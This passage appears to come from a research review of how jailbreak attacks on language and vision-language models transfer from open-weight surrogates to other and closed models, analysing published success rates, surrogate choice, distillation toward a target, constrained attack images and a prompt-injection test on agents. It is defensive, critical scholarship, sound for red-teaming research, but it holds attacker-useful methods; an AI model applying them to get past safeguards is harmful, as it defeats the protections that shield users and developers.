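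Finally, they bypassed the encoder and the connector and optimised the vectors that the connector would normally pass to the language model. These attacks transferred to other vision-language models, which suggests that the obstacle to transfer lies in the path from pixels to those vectors. But the vectors are much like soft prompts, which failed to transfer between unrelated language models, so the attacks presumably transferred only to models with closely related language models. The method cannot be used against a closed service, which accepts pixels and computes the vectors itself.

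The experiments support the account for models with a connector. Chameleon is harder to explain because its image tokens enter the network in the same way as its text tokens, yet attack images still failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues did not test such models, and suggest that they may also represent images differently from one another. This may be true, but the account can predict transfer only if someone measures the similarity of the representations before the attack, instead of inferring it from the attack's failure.

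### Too much freedom or too demanding a goal

Schaeffer and colleagues offer a different explanation, that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10^104 possible attack strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels, each with three colour values of 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight at once, which would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one.

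The freedom to change many pixel values cannot fully explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because attacks on image classifiers have the same freedom and often transfer. But the attacks that transfer best between classifiers are untargeted, while an image jailbreak must make the model write a harmful answer to the user's request, which is closer to a targeted attack. Targeted attacks from a single surrogate almost never transferred between the large classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested. Seen this way, the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer differs less from the classifier results than the usual comparison implies.

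Gupta and colleagues accept that the attack's goal may affect transfer. They note that studies reporting successful transfer often aimed only at toxic language, optimised an image for one request, or put meaningful content such as text into the image. They do not know which of these differences is decisive. Optimising an image for one request probably is not, since Rando and colleagues also optimised a separate image for each request and transfer did not improve.

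*Align is not Enough* (2025) paired altered images with attack strings, using MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA as surrogates. The combination improved results on the surrogate but lost much of its effect on other models.

### Weak optimisation

The third possibility is that the early searches found poor images and a better search would find ones that transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, since they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that images optimised by the standard method on LLaVA-1.5 were very fragile. Changing the surrogate's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make an image fail on the model it was made for. The search also relied increasingly on fine pixel detail that carries little meaning. An attack that fails after a small change to its surrogate is unlikely to work on a different model, which is consistent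 with the loss of transfer between saved copies.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, also called *FORCE*, favours images that keep working when slightly altered and reduces the influence of fine detail. Its benefits were modest. With one image per request, the standard method succeeded on 26% to 53% of 100 requests across three targets structured similarly to the surrogate, and *FORCE* succeeded on 26% to 55%. On Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, *FORCE* reached only 11% and 2%, even with up to 100 images per request. Lin and colleagues attribute these low figures to "early fusion" of images and text. That label is doubtful because both models use a separate vision encoder, and stronger safety training could equally explain their resistance.

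The main comparisons also lack a success rate without an attack. This matters for LLaVA-1.6, one of the easier targets. *FORCE* succeeded against it on 44% of a larger set of requests, trying 100 images per request. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model complied with 21% of requests from that set when asked plainly. The judges differed, so the figures can't be subtracted, but the model's willingness to comply and the repeated tries probably account for part of the apparent transfer.

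### Later successes with constrained images

Cui and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that better optimisation can make image jailbreaks transfer. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL 7B for use with many requests. During the search they moved, rotated and resized the image at random and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also changed the loss to reward answers close in meaning to the intended one instead of an exact sequence of words. The resulting image contained letter-like patterns, which other models may recognise because most have learnt to read text in pictures.

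The attack also rewords the request, so a fair test of the image has to keep the wording fixed. The table shows success rates on one set of requests. The last three columns use the reworded request, and the unconstrained image is made with the new loss but without the limits.

| Model | Plain request | Reworded request, no image | With unconstrained image | With constrained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
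| Qwen2-VL 7B (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, almost all of the rise came from the new wording, so the total of 92.9% is almost no evidence about the effect of images. On the other three targets, the constrained image added between 28 and 62 percentage points to the effect of the wording. The unconstrained image added much less, although it worked well on the surrogate, which supports the view that too much freedom was part of the problem. The results also show that one image can work for many requests and still transfer, and that a connector does not rule out transfer between separately trained models. They are consistent with Gupta and colleagues' account if different models represent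 letter-like shapes more similarly than they represent arbitrary pixel patterns, but nobody has tested that.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported still higher transfer rates. Its method searches for a continuous path of successful images between two starting points and selects from it. Images optimised on Qwen3-VL 8B succeeded on 70.0% of requests to InternVL3.5 8B and 78.6% to Gemma 3 12B, compared with about 5% for plain text requests. Small classifiers trained on the target models' responses to earlier attack images guide the search, so the method is not a pure transfer attack. But *FORCE*, which needs no such information, reached 66.1% and 74.6% in the same test, so the extra knowledge of the targets added only about four points.

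These figures for *FORCE* are hard to reconcile with the 2% and 11% that its developers reported on two other recent models. The tests used different surrogates, targets, requests and judges, any of which could explain the difference. The later comparison also measured its baseline without an image, so it doesn't show how the targets would have responded to an ordinary picture. One odd result suggests that the quality of the search still matters a great deal. For malware requests, images optimised on Qwen3-VL succeeded on 28% of attempts against InternVL3.5, while images the same researchers optimised directly on InternVL3.5 succeeded on only 10%.

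The 2024 findings therefore hold for images optimised without constraints, but no longer for image jailbreaks in general. Schaeffer and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that they did not claim transferable attacks were impossible.

### Choosing a surrogate

The results of Schaeffer and colleagues show that for unconstrained images to transfer, the surrogate must have a connector nearly identical to the target's, as well as the same encoder or language model. An attacker who knew which encoder or language model a closed model contains could still hardly know the details of its connector.

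The effect of model complexity on transfer has been tested only to a limited extent. Cui and colleagues used Qwen2-VL models with two and seven billion parameters as surrogates and Qwen2.5-VL models with three, seven and 32 billion as targets. Transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and with a smaller target. Both trends contradict the classical regularities if size is used as a measure of complexity. But size is a poor measure of complexity, for the same reasons as with attack strings, and two surrogates from one family are too few to establish a rule.

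The surrogate's safety training may matter more. Cui and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well from LLaVA-1.6 than from their other surrogates, and they attribute this to LLaVA-1.6's weak safety training. This fits the explanation already suggested for why Llama 2 works well as a surrogate for attack strings, which is that a search against a model that refuses firmly has to find a stronger attack.

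The surrogate regularity rests on the idea that an attack should not depend on the quirks of one training run. That idea has held up better than the advice drawn from it. Cui and colleagues reduced this dependence by constraining the image, without changing the surrogate. This is more practical for someone who can only download finished models, but it makes the choice of surrogate less useful for forecasting.

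### What perpendicular gradients would predict

None of these studies compares the transfer of image jailbreaks with gradient alignment, although alignment would be easier to measure for images than for attack strings. If two models accept images of the same size, their input gradients have matching entries, one for each colour value of each pixel. The images used by Schaeffer and colleagues have 786,432 such values, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.001.

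The first-order formula shows what near-perpendicular gradients would imply for an attack on several models. Suppose N surrogates have input gradients of equal length ‖g‖, all perpendicular to one another. The sum of these gradients has length √N ‖g‖, so a step of length ε along it lowers each surrogate's loss by

ε‖g‖/√N

With eight surrogates, a step lowers each model's loss by about 35% as much as a step aimed at that model alone. If a ninth model's gradient is perpendicular to the other eight, its loss does not change. The attack can therefore lower the loss on every surrogate without lowering it on the target, which is the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues found with varied models. However, the formula also predicts that progress on each of the eight models should be almost three times slower than on a single model, whereas the experiment needed about the same number of steps. The formula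 describes one small step, and a long search through a curved loss may behave differently.

The saved copies of a single model offer a simple test of the gradient regularity. Transfer declined steadily as training continued, so if the regularity holds, gradient alignment with the original copy should decline too. The pair trained in one and two stages would provide a stricter test, because the two models have identical parts and attacks did not transfer between them. If their gradients were well aligned, the regularity would fail for image jailbreaks even under conditions that researchers fully control.

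## Measuring and increasing the similarity between surrogate and target

Gradient alignment has not yet been measured between language models, but some researchers have looked for a predictor of transfer in the models' internal representations. If two models represent the same prompts as similar, a jailbreak that gets past one model's refusals may get past the other's for the same reason. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested this idea on 20 open-weight models, then trained some surrogates to resemble their targets more closely.

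Unlike gradient alignment, representation similarity requires neither a loss nor gradients with matching entries. Angell and colleagues compute it from harmless prompts, and it can compare models with different tokenisers and numbers of dimensions. But it is coarser, because two models could group prompts in the same way and still react differently when one of those prompts changes slightly. It also requires access to both models' activations.

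### Counting shared neighbours

Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 everyday instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Each entry in these lists is a link from one prompt to another. If G is the set of links in one model and G′ the set in the other, then

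similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is the number of links the models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

Suppose each of four prompts, A to D, is linked only to its nearest neighbour. If one model places the prompts at 0, 1, 5 and 7 along a line, its links are A→B, B→A, C→D and D→C. If another places them at 0, 10, 25 and 45, its links are A→B, B→A, C→B and D→C. The models share three of five distinct links, so their similarity is 0.6. Only the order of the distances counts, so the second model's larger distances don't affect the score, and rotating all its positions wouldn't either.

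If the two models share a fraction q of their neighbours, their similarity is q/(2 − q), so models that share half score only 0.33. Two models with unrelated lists would share about one neighbour in 100 and score about 0.005.

A similarity score can sensibly ignore rotation when the attack is on a model's input. Input attacks transfer perfectly between the two rotated networks in the theorem of Gupta and colleagues, so the networks' score of 1 would be correct. For attacks on internal activations, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) argues that transfer occurs only when the models' internal geometries correlate. Shared neighbours would be a poor test of this claim, because a rotation can defeat the attack without changing the score.

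The measure also has the same value in both directions, so it cannot explain why transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 was better in one direction than in the other. It could still help an attacker choose between surrogates for one target.

### Twenty models and 33 kinds of jailbreak

The 20 models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million answers in total. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. Collecting ten answers mattered because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1, so a single answer could have made the same prompt look like a complete failure or a complete success.

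A prompt's strength on the surrogate is its average score over the ten answers. A prompt succeeds on the target if the best of ten answers scores at least 0.5. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, Angell and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well strength on one predicted success on the other. The AUROC is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that fails. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They then averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which left 190 different results.

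No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, while some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. In this sample, similarity looked sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these (15 pairs), and three were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. One candidate is model family, since models from the same family were more similar than models from different families. They also often share training data or learn from one another's outputs, either of which could give them common weaknesses. Wertheizer and colleagues found the opposite relation across families, which is another reason for caution about a plot that pools pairs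 within and across families. The choice of layer may also slightly inflate the correlation, because the researchers chose four-fifths of the depth for predicting transfer best.

The AUROC measures whether the surrogate ranks prompts in the right order, not how many of them work. It could be high even for a target that resists nearly every prompt, if the few that succeed are the strongest ones. It could also be high for two dissimilar models if some strategies work better than others on every model. Angell and colleagues found that prompts in which the model plays a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Any surrogate on which persona prompts work better than cipher prompts would get much of the ranking right for almost any target, which may be why some dissimilar pairs had such high AUROCs.

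A listener at the talk pointed out a more serious weakness in the claim that similarity is sufficient. A model before refusal training and the same model afterwards would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but only the trained one would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that such a counterexample could exist, and replied that finding a correlation with harmless prompts is the stronger result because those prompts do not involve refusal. That is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but it does not show that similarity is sufficient. All 20 models had received safety training, so the sample contained no pair like the one the listener described.

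These results also provide little evidence about optimised attack strings. Only two of the 33 strategies used them, accounting for 626 of the 10,329 prompts, and the strings were taken from earlier work. Most of the other strategies were role-play, persuasion, encodings or instructions about the form of the answer. None of the prompts in this part of the study came from a search on the surrogate, so it tested whether the same existing jailbreaks work on two models, not whether a new attack developed on one transfers to the other.

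### Training a surrogate to imitate its target

To get beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues increased the similarity through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. In three pairs from different families, they trained the surrogate on the target's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals to preserve its safety training, and never used the target's answers to harmful requests.

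With Qwen 2.5 14B as the surrogate and Gemma 2 27B as the target, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours the two models agreed on rose from about 44% to about 59%. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. These are large gains, given that few of the original pairs had scored above 0.5. Distillation within a family made almost no difference, perhaps because those models were already so similar.

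Measuring transfer before and after distillation gives better evidence than comparing ready-made pairs of surrogate and target, because the target, the harmful requests, the judge, and the surrogate's size, tokeniser and original training all stay the same. If transfer improves, something the distillation did must be responsible.

The researchers measured transfer in two ways, and the results mean different things. They first took the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, kept those that were strong on the surrogate, and averaged their scores on the target. This average rose for all three pairs because distillation changed which prompts counted as strong. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so no prompt became more effective. Suppose four prompts are strong on the surrogate and score 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0 on the target, an average of 0.35. If the surrogate refuses the last two after distillation,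 they no longer count as strong, and the average of the remaining two is 0.7.

Something like this happened with a well-known role-play prompt. It worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, the target. After distillation from Llama, Qwen was much more likely to refuse the prompt too. Such a surrogate would help an attacker better predict which prompts will work on the target, but it wouldn't make the attack itself stronger.

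In the other test, which did produce new attacks, Angell and colleagues ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on each surrogate before and after distillation, then compared strings that were equally strong on their own surrogate. Strings from the distilled surrogate transferred better in all three pairs, with larger gains for the larger models. This is direct evidence that training a surrogate to imitate its target can improve it. It also gives some support to Zou and colleagues' guess that strings from Vicuna worked on GPT models because Vicuna had learnt from ChatGPT's outputs.

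It is less clear that the rise in representation similarity caused the improvement, because distillation also changes other things, including style. The search optimised each string towards a harmful answer that the surrogate had written with its refusals disabled. A surrogate trained on the target's answers probably words its own more as the target would, so its strings may be optimised towards replies that the target is more likely to give. That could help even if the internal representations had not changed.

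Distillation may also make a surrogate more or less likely to refuse. In the role-play example, it made the surrogate safer. But *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2025) trained three open-weight models on refusals from OpenAI's closed model o1-mini, and jailbreaks then succeeded more often on all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. If a surrogate that refuses firmly yields stronger attack strings, as the comparisons of Llama 2 and Vicuna suggested, a change in refusal could alter transfer even if the surrogate became no more similar to the target.

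The changes during training are inconclusive because similarity and transfer did not rise together. Similarity jumped early and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different path. Angell and colleagues reasonably attribute this to measuring similarity at one layer, when transfer depends on the whole model.

A simple control would be to train the same surrogate on a third model's answers to the same instructions, then test its strings on the original target. If they transferred just as well, resemblance to the target would not be the reason. A listener at the talk similarly asked whether the surrogate that had become safer had learnt this from the target or would have become safer with any further training. Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. With three pairs, one kind of optimised attack and no target above 27 billion parameters, the experiment provides good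 evidence for distillation but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### Models with a common ancestor

A surrogate may resemble its target without any effort by the attacker, because many companies build their services by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *One Leak Away*, using eight released, safety-trained chat models. They fine-tuned each on five harmless tasks, such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems and writing code. They then optimised attack strings on the original models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions.

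The table shows the average success rate over the five versions of each model. A string counts only if it works on both the model it was optimised on and the target. The last column shows results for Zou and colleagues' method of optimising on several surrogates at once, without using the target's ancestry.

| Original model | Strings optimised on the fine-tuned target | Strings optimised on its original | Strings optimised on several surrogates |
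|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

Strings from the original model outperformed strings from several surrogates in six of the eight cases, often by a wide margin. But they were still only between a third and a little over half as effective as a direct attack on the target. This fits Lin and colleagues' account of overfitting, since even fine-tuning on harmless tasks changes the parameters the strings depend on.

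Tan and colleagues then tested whether they could use the original model's activations to predict which strings would still work after fine-tuning. They trained a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, to separate strings that worked on both models from the rest. They trained it on four fine-tuned versions and tested it on a fifth. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose in deeper layers and reached about 75% from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the fifth version was the only one fine-tuned on mathematics.

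That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many strings survived. In the table, 24.4% of the strings from Llama 2 7B did. On data with the same mix, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time. The rise in accuracy with depth does suggest that the classifiers found a real pattern, and so does the attack that Tan and colleagues built on them. That attack used the classifiers to steer its search and had success rates of 63% to 89% across the eight models. But it also replaced Greedy Coordinate Gradient with a different kind of search. Another method that steers by activations, without the transfer classifiers, reached 26% to 76%, so the classifiers account for only part of the gain over plain strings.

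Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, report what looks like the opposite result. They lightly fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, changing only a small set of added weights, and strings that had been highly successful on the originals dropped to zero on the fine-tuned versions. (Their success rate leaves out any string that the defence can trace by its unusual tokens, but strings made on the originals would rarely contain those tokens.)

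The purpose of the fine-tuning probably explains the difference. Tan and colleagues trained their models on harmless tasks, which should have done little to change how the models respond to a harmful request with an attack string added. Du and colleagues were building a defence against such strings, so they trained on harmful questions followed by random strings, some of which contained rare "trap" tokens. The training sets a minimum loss for a harmful answer when a trap token is present and pushes the loss higher still when there is none, so harmful answers should become improbable after either kind of string. The amount of fine-tuning cannot be the main reason for the difference, since the lighter change had the greater effect.

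Including harmful questions in the training is also not enough. When Du and colleagues used the same questions and schedule for ordinary refusal training, the success rate of a direct attack with readable prompts fell from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna, but stayed at about 61% on Qwen. Those prompts were optimised afresh on each model, so the comparison does not show whether older strings would still have worked after this training.

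The defended models are close to the listener's counterexample. Their scores on general tests changed by at most about six points, so they probably still represent harmless prompts much as the originals do. If so, each original and its defended version are highly similar, yet strings do not transfer between them. Measuring the shared neighbours of these pairs would be a quick test of whether similarity is sufficient for transfer.

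A defence of this kind can also make a model less useful as a surrogate. Strings optimised on the defended Llama 3 8B were 61.4% less successful on other open-weight models than strings optimised on the undefended version. The other two defended models showed no consistent reduction, so a developer could not rely on this effect.

Knowing that a service runs on a fine-tuned Llama model helps an attacker predict whether an attack will transfer, but the prediction also depends on whether the company trained the model to resist attacks. Companies seldom publish this, and comparing the surrogate and target on harmless prompts would not reveal it.

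### What a closed model's answers can reveal

Angell and colleagues' neighbour lists and Tan and colleagues' classifiers both use activations. The classifiers need activations only from the original model, so they could in principle be used when a closed service's model is derived from a known open-weight one. If a company trained its model from scratch, outsiders have access only to the model's answers.

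Distillation can work with answers alone. Angell and colleagues' targets were open-weight models that they treated as closed during training, and the o1-mini study shows that researchers can train open-weight models on a closed model's outputs. But the outsider could not measure whether the surrogate's representations had moved closer to the target's, and would have to judge progress by how well the surrogate imitated the target's answers. In the three open pairs, imitation was an imperfect guide to transfer.

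*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) instead compares models by their behaviour. Across 82 models from 24 providers, it used the results of fully evaluated models to predict which others were susceptible to jailbreaks, with about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation needs. The predictions reached an AUPRC of 0.94, where 1 would mean that every susceptible model ranked above every resistant one. Random ranking scores roughly the share of models that are susceptible, so the more of these models were susceptible, the less impressive 0.94 is.

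Behaviour was also a better guide than provider when Helm and colleagues chose which model's optimised defence to reuse on another model. Choosing by behaviour did 4.1% better than choosing a model from the same provider, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.004). This suggests that the model most similar to a given model does not always come from the same company.

The method has an advantage for closed services because answers reflect the whole system, including hidden instructions and filters. Helm and colleagues also applied it to 100 configurations of a single base model, which a comparison of weights could not distinguish. But it predicts a system's general susceptibility, while an attacker choosing a surrogate needs to know whether attacks from that particular model will transfer. Researchers could test whether behaviour also predicts this by using open-weight models,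 where they can measure behavioural similarity, shared neighbours and the transfer of strings on the same pairs.

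## Attack strings sent to closed language models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported the first reliable transfer of automatically generated attack strings to closed language models. They optimised two strings jointly on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They then tested the strings on five commercial models with 388 other requests.

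| Addition to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three strings joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
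| Any of these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the last row, where a request counts as a success if any of the four strings works. (The paper's text gives slightly different rates, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.) A single string succeeded much less often, especially on GPT-4.

The PaLM-2 figures use an even more lenient standard. The model's answers varied between tries, so the researchers collected eight per request and counted a success if any was harmful. If every request had the same chance on each try, a rate of 36.1% over eight tries would mean about 5.4% per try. The 66.0% in the last row is based on up to 32 answers per request.

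Attack success on the closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates was still falling slightly. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting to the surrogates. Lin and colleagues later found that attack strings depend on one model's parameters, which is consistent with that interpretation.

### The Vicuna explanation

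Zou and colleagues based their suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT on image classifiers, where attacks built on a distilled copy of a model transfer to that model better than attacks built on an unrelated one. If they are right, an attacker should choose a surrogate based on which models it descends from or has learnt from, rather than on its complexity.

Their results give this only weak support. The better Vicuna string succeeded about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its gain over the rate without an attack was only six percentage points larger on GPT-3.5. Vicuna may resemble both models because they share a developer, but the Vicuna strings also had some success on Google's PaLM-2 with the extra tries. Success rates were much higher on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 only when the researchers added Guanaco as a surrogate or joined the strings.

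Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by distilling other closed models in the same way. Shah, Sharma and colleagues came close in *LoFT* (2023). They took 25 harmful requests, blanked out some of the words, and had a closed model fill in the gaps to produce many similar requests. They collected the same model's answers, removed the refusals, and fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and 13B on the rest. They repeated this with Claude, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the source of the answers. The aim was a surrogate that imitates its target closely only near the harmful requests, where the search for an attack string takes place.

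People judged whether the resulting answers were relevant and harmful.

| Surrogates | Success on Claude | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna without further training | 0.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna trained on Claude's answers | 0.0% | 43.6% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 0.0% | 14.6% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna trained on GPT-4's answers | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

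Training surrogates on GPT-3.5's answers tripled the attack success rate on GPT-3.5, as the lineage explanation predicts, but training them on Claude's answers raised it ninefold. Training on GPT-4's answers did not improve attacks on GPT-4. The surrogates trained on Claude's answers were the best for attacking both OpenAI models but were useless against Claude itself. Zou and colleagues had similarly found that, among the surrogates they compared, Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs gave the highest average success across a group of black-box models.

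Shah and colleagues attribute Claude's advantage to its reworded requests, which stayed closer to the originals than GPT-3.5's did. They may be right, in which case the main cause is the quality of the training data rather than resemblance to the target. The advantage could also be due to chance, since searches vary so much in quality. A single string containing the word "football" seems to have had a large effect on the GPT-4 results, as most of GPT-4's answers were about football whatever the request.

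Strings from surrogates without Vicuna's history also work on GPT-3.5. In *Guiding not Forcing*, strings optimised on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with a lightly adapted version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 57.3% and 46.8% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, respectively. The same strings succeeded on under 19% of requests to Vicuna 7B, which should have been about as vulnerable if it closely resembled GPT-3.5. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 strings that other researchers had optimised on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. For 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, at least one of the many strings it generated worked.

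GPT-3.5 therefore seems easy to attack with strings from many sources. Training a surrogate to imitate its target may still improve it, as happened in the distillation experiment on open models, but imitation isn't needed to explain the high success rates on GPT-3.5.

### A few strings that transfer widely

Meade and colleagues, whose strings mostly failed on preference-trained open models, also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using the list of refusal phrases to judge success, they reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They averaged over three strings for each set of surrogates, so they could have missed a rare string that transferred well.

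In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) optimised 50 strings on a single open model, each for a different harmful request, and then tried every string on all 50 requests. Fewer than 10% of the strings worked across many requests and models, but those few worked very well. On Mistral 7B, strings optimised on another model succeeded on 22% of requests when each was used only for its own request, while the best single string succeeded on 82% of all the requests.

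This is surprising, since a string optimised for a request should work at least as well on that request as one optimised for something else. Huang and colleagues give three reasons why it does not. First, the search is far from finding the best string, and its results vary widely between random starting points. Second, some requests reliably produce better strings than others. Third, the usual loss may predict success poorly, even on the surrogate.

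They tested the third idea by changing the loss. The new loss penalises activation along the surrogate's refusal direction, and replaces the standard agreeing opening with an answer the surrogate gives when its refusals are switched off. The table shows how well the best single string or prompt from Llama 3 8B worked on 50 new requests. AutoDAN, a different method, evolves readable prompts from a hand-written start.

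| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient with the new loss | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with the new loss | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

Every row uses the same surrogate, so the surrogate cannot explain the differences. The strings improved partly because the original search rarely succeeded on Llama 3 itself. When each string was tested on Llama 3 with its own request, the success rate was 2% with the old loss and 58% with the new one. As with the open models, a surrogate that refuses firmly is useful only if the search on it succeeds.

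The best string's success rate is a useful forecast only if an attacker can find out which string is best. In their tests on open models, Huang and colleagues chose the best string for each target by trying all the strings on that target. With 50 strings and 50 requests, this takes 2,500 queries, which a closed service might notice. The results show that transferable strings exist and are not very rare, but they don't provide a way to recognise one in advance.

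### Newer targets and missing tests

Better search methods have not made plain attack strings work as well on newer models as on older ones. A string from *TAO-Attack* succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for one from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The same *TAO-Attack* string succeeded on only 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. The counting was fairly strict, since each request was tried only once and people did a final check, but the test included the 25 requests used to make the string.

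In another 2026 comparison, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* found that transferred strings succeeded on 31.33% of requests to GPT-4.1 and none to GPT-5. But the paper's own strongest method, which optimises for the meaning of the answer rather than its exact wording, succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5.

Results for prompt injection are similar. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, strings optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test needed no judge because it checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, for example by sending an email. These strings had a different purpose from a jailbreak, so the low rates are weak evidence of how firmly the models refuse harmful requests.

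All these targets date from 2025 or earlier. There seems to be no published test of optimised strings on a closed model released in 2026. New papers often use much older targets; Rajput and Subramanyam's paper appeared in November 2026, but its only closed targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

Researchers probably test new methods on the models that earlier papers used because this makes it easiest to compare the methods. Success rates of zero, like those on GPT-5, would not show which method is better. Cost is probably another reason. Huang and colleagues tried all 50 of their strings on only some of the closed models because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were particularly expensive to run.

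Attackers who can query the target also have better options, such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a language model writes readable attacks and revises them based on the target's replies. In the prompt injection study, it succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, even though Greedy Coordinate Gradient could use the model's gradients. The paper attributes the gap to unstable optimisation when computing time is limited. On GPT-5, the readable attacks succeeded about 5% of the time, and in about 30% of cases when the attacker had four independent attempts.

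An attacker can also use a surrogate to assist a search that queries the target. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) used this approach to make GPT-3.5 Turbo produce exact harmful strings, a result the paper describes as impossible with transfer alone. The attacker then has less need to predict transfer, because the target's replies show whether the attack is making progress.

### Filters, patches and judges

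An attack string may fail on a closed service because of an input or output filter rather than the model itself. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website appeared to filter messages before the model saw them, while the API did not, so the same model could look more resistant on the website. Huang and colleagues saw signs that an input filter on OpenAI's o1 rejected some of their prompts, and they expect that success rates would have been higher without it.

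A developer may also have patched the system against known strings. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack before publishing it, and expected the printed examples to stop working. Blocking those examples cannot explain why the strings in *TAO-Attack* failed on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini, because those strings were newly optimised. The failures could be explained by a filter that detects nonsensical text in general, hidden instructions from the developer, or further safety training.

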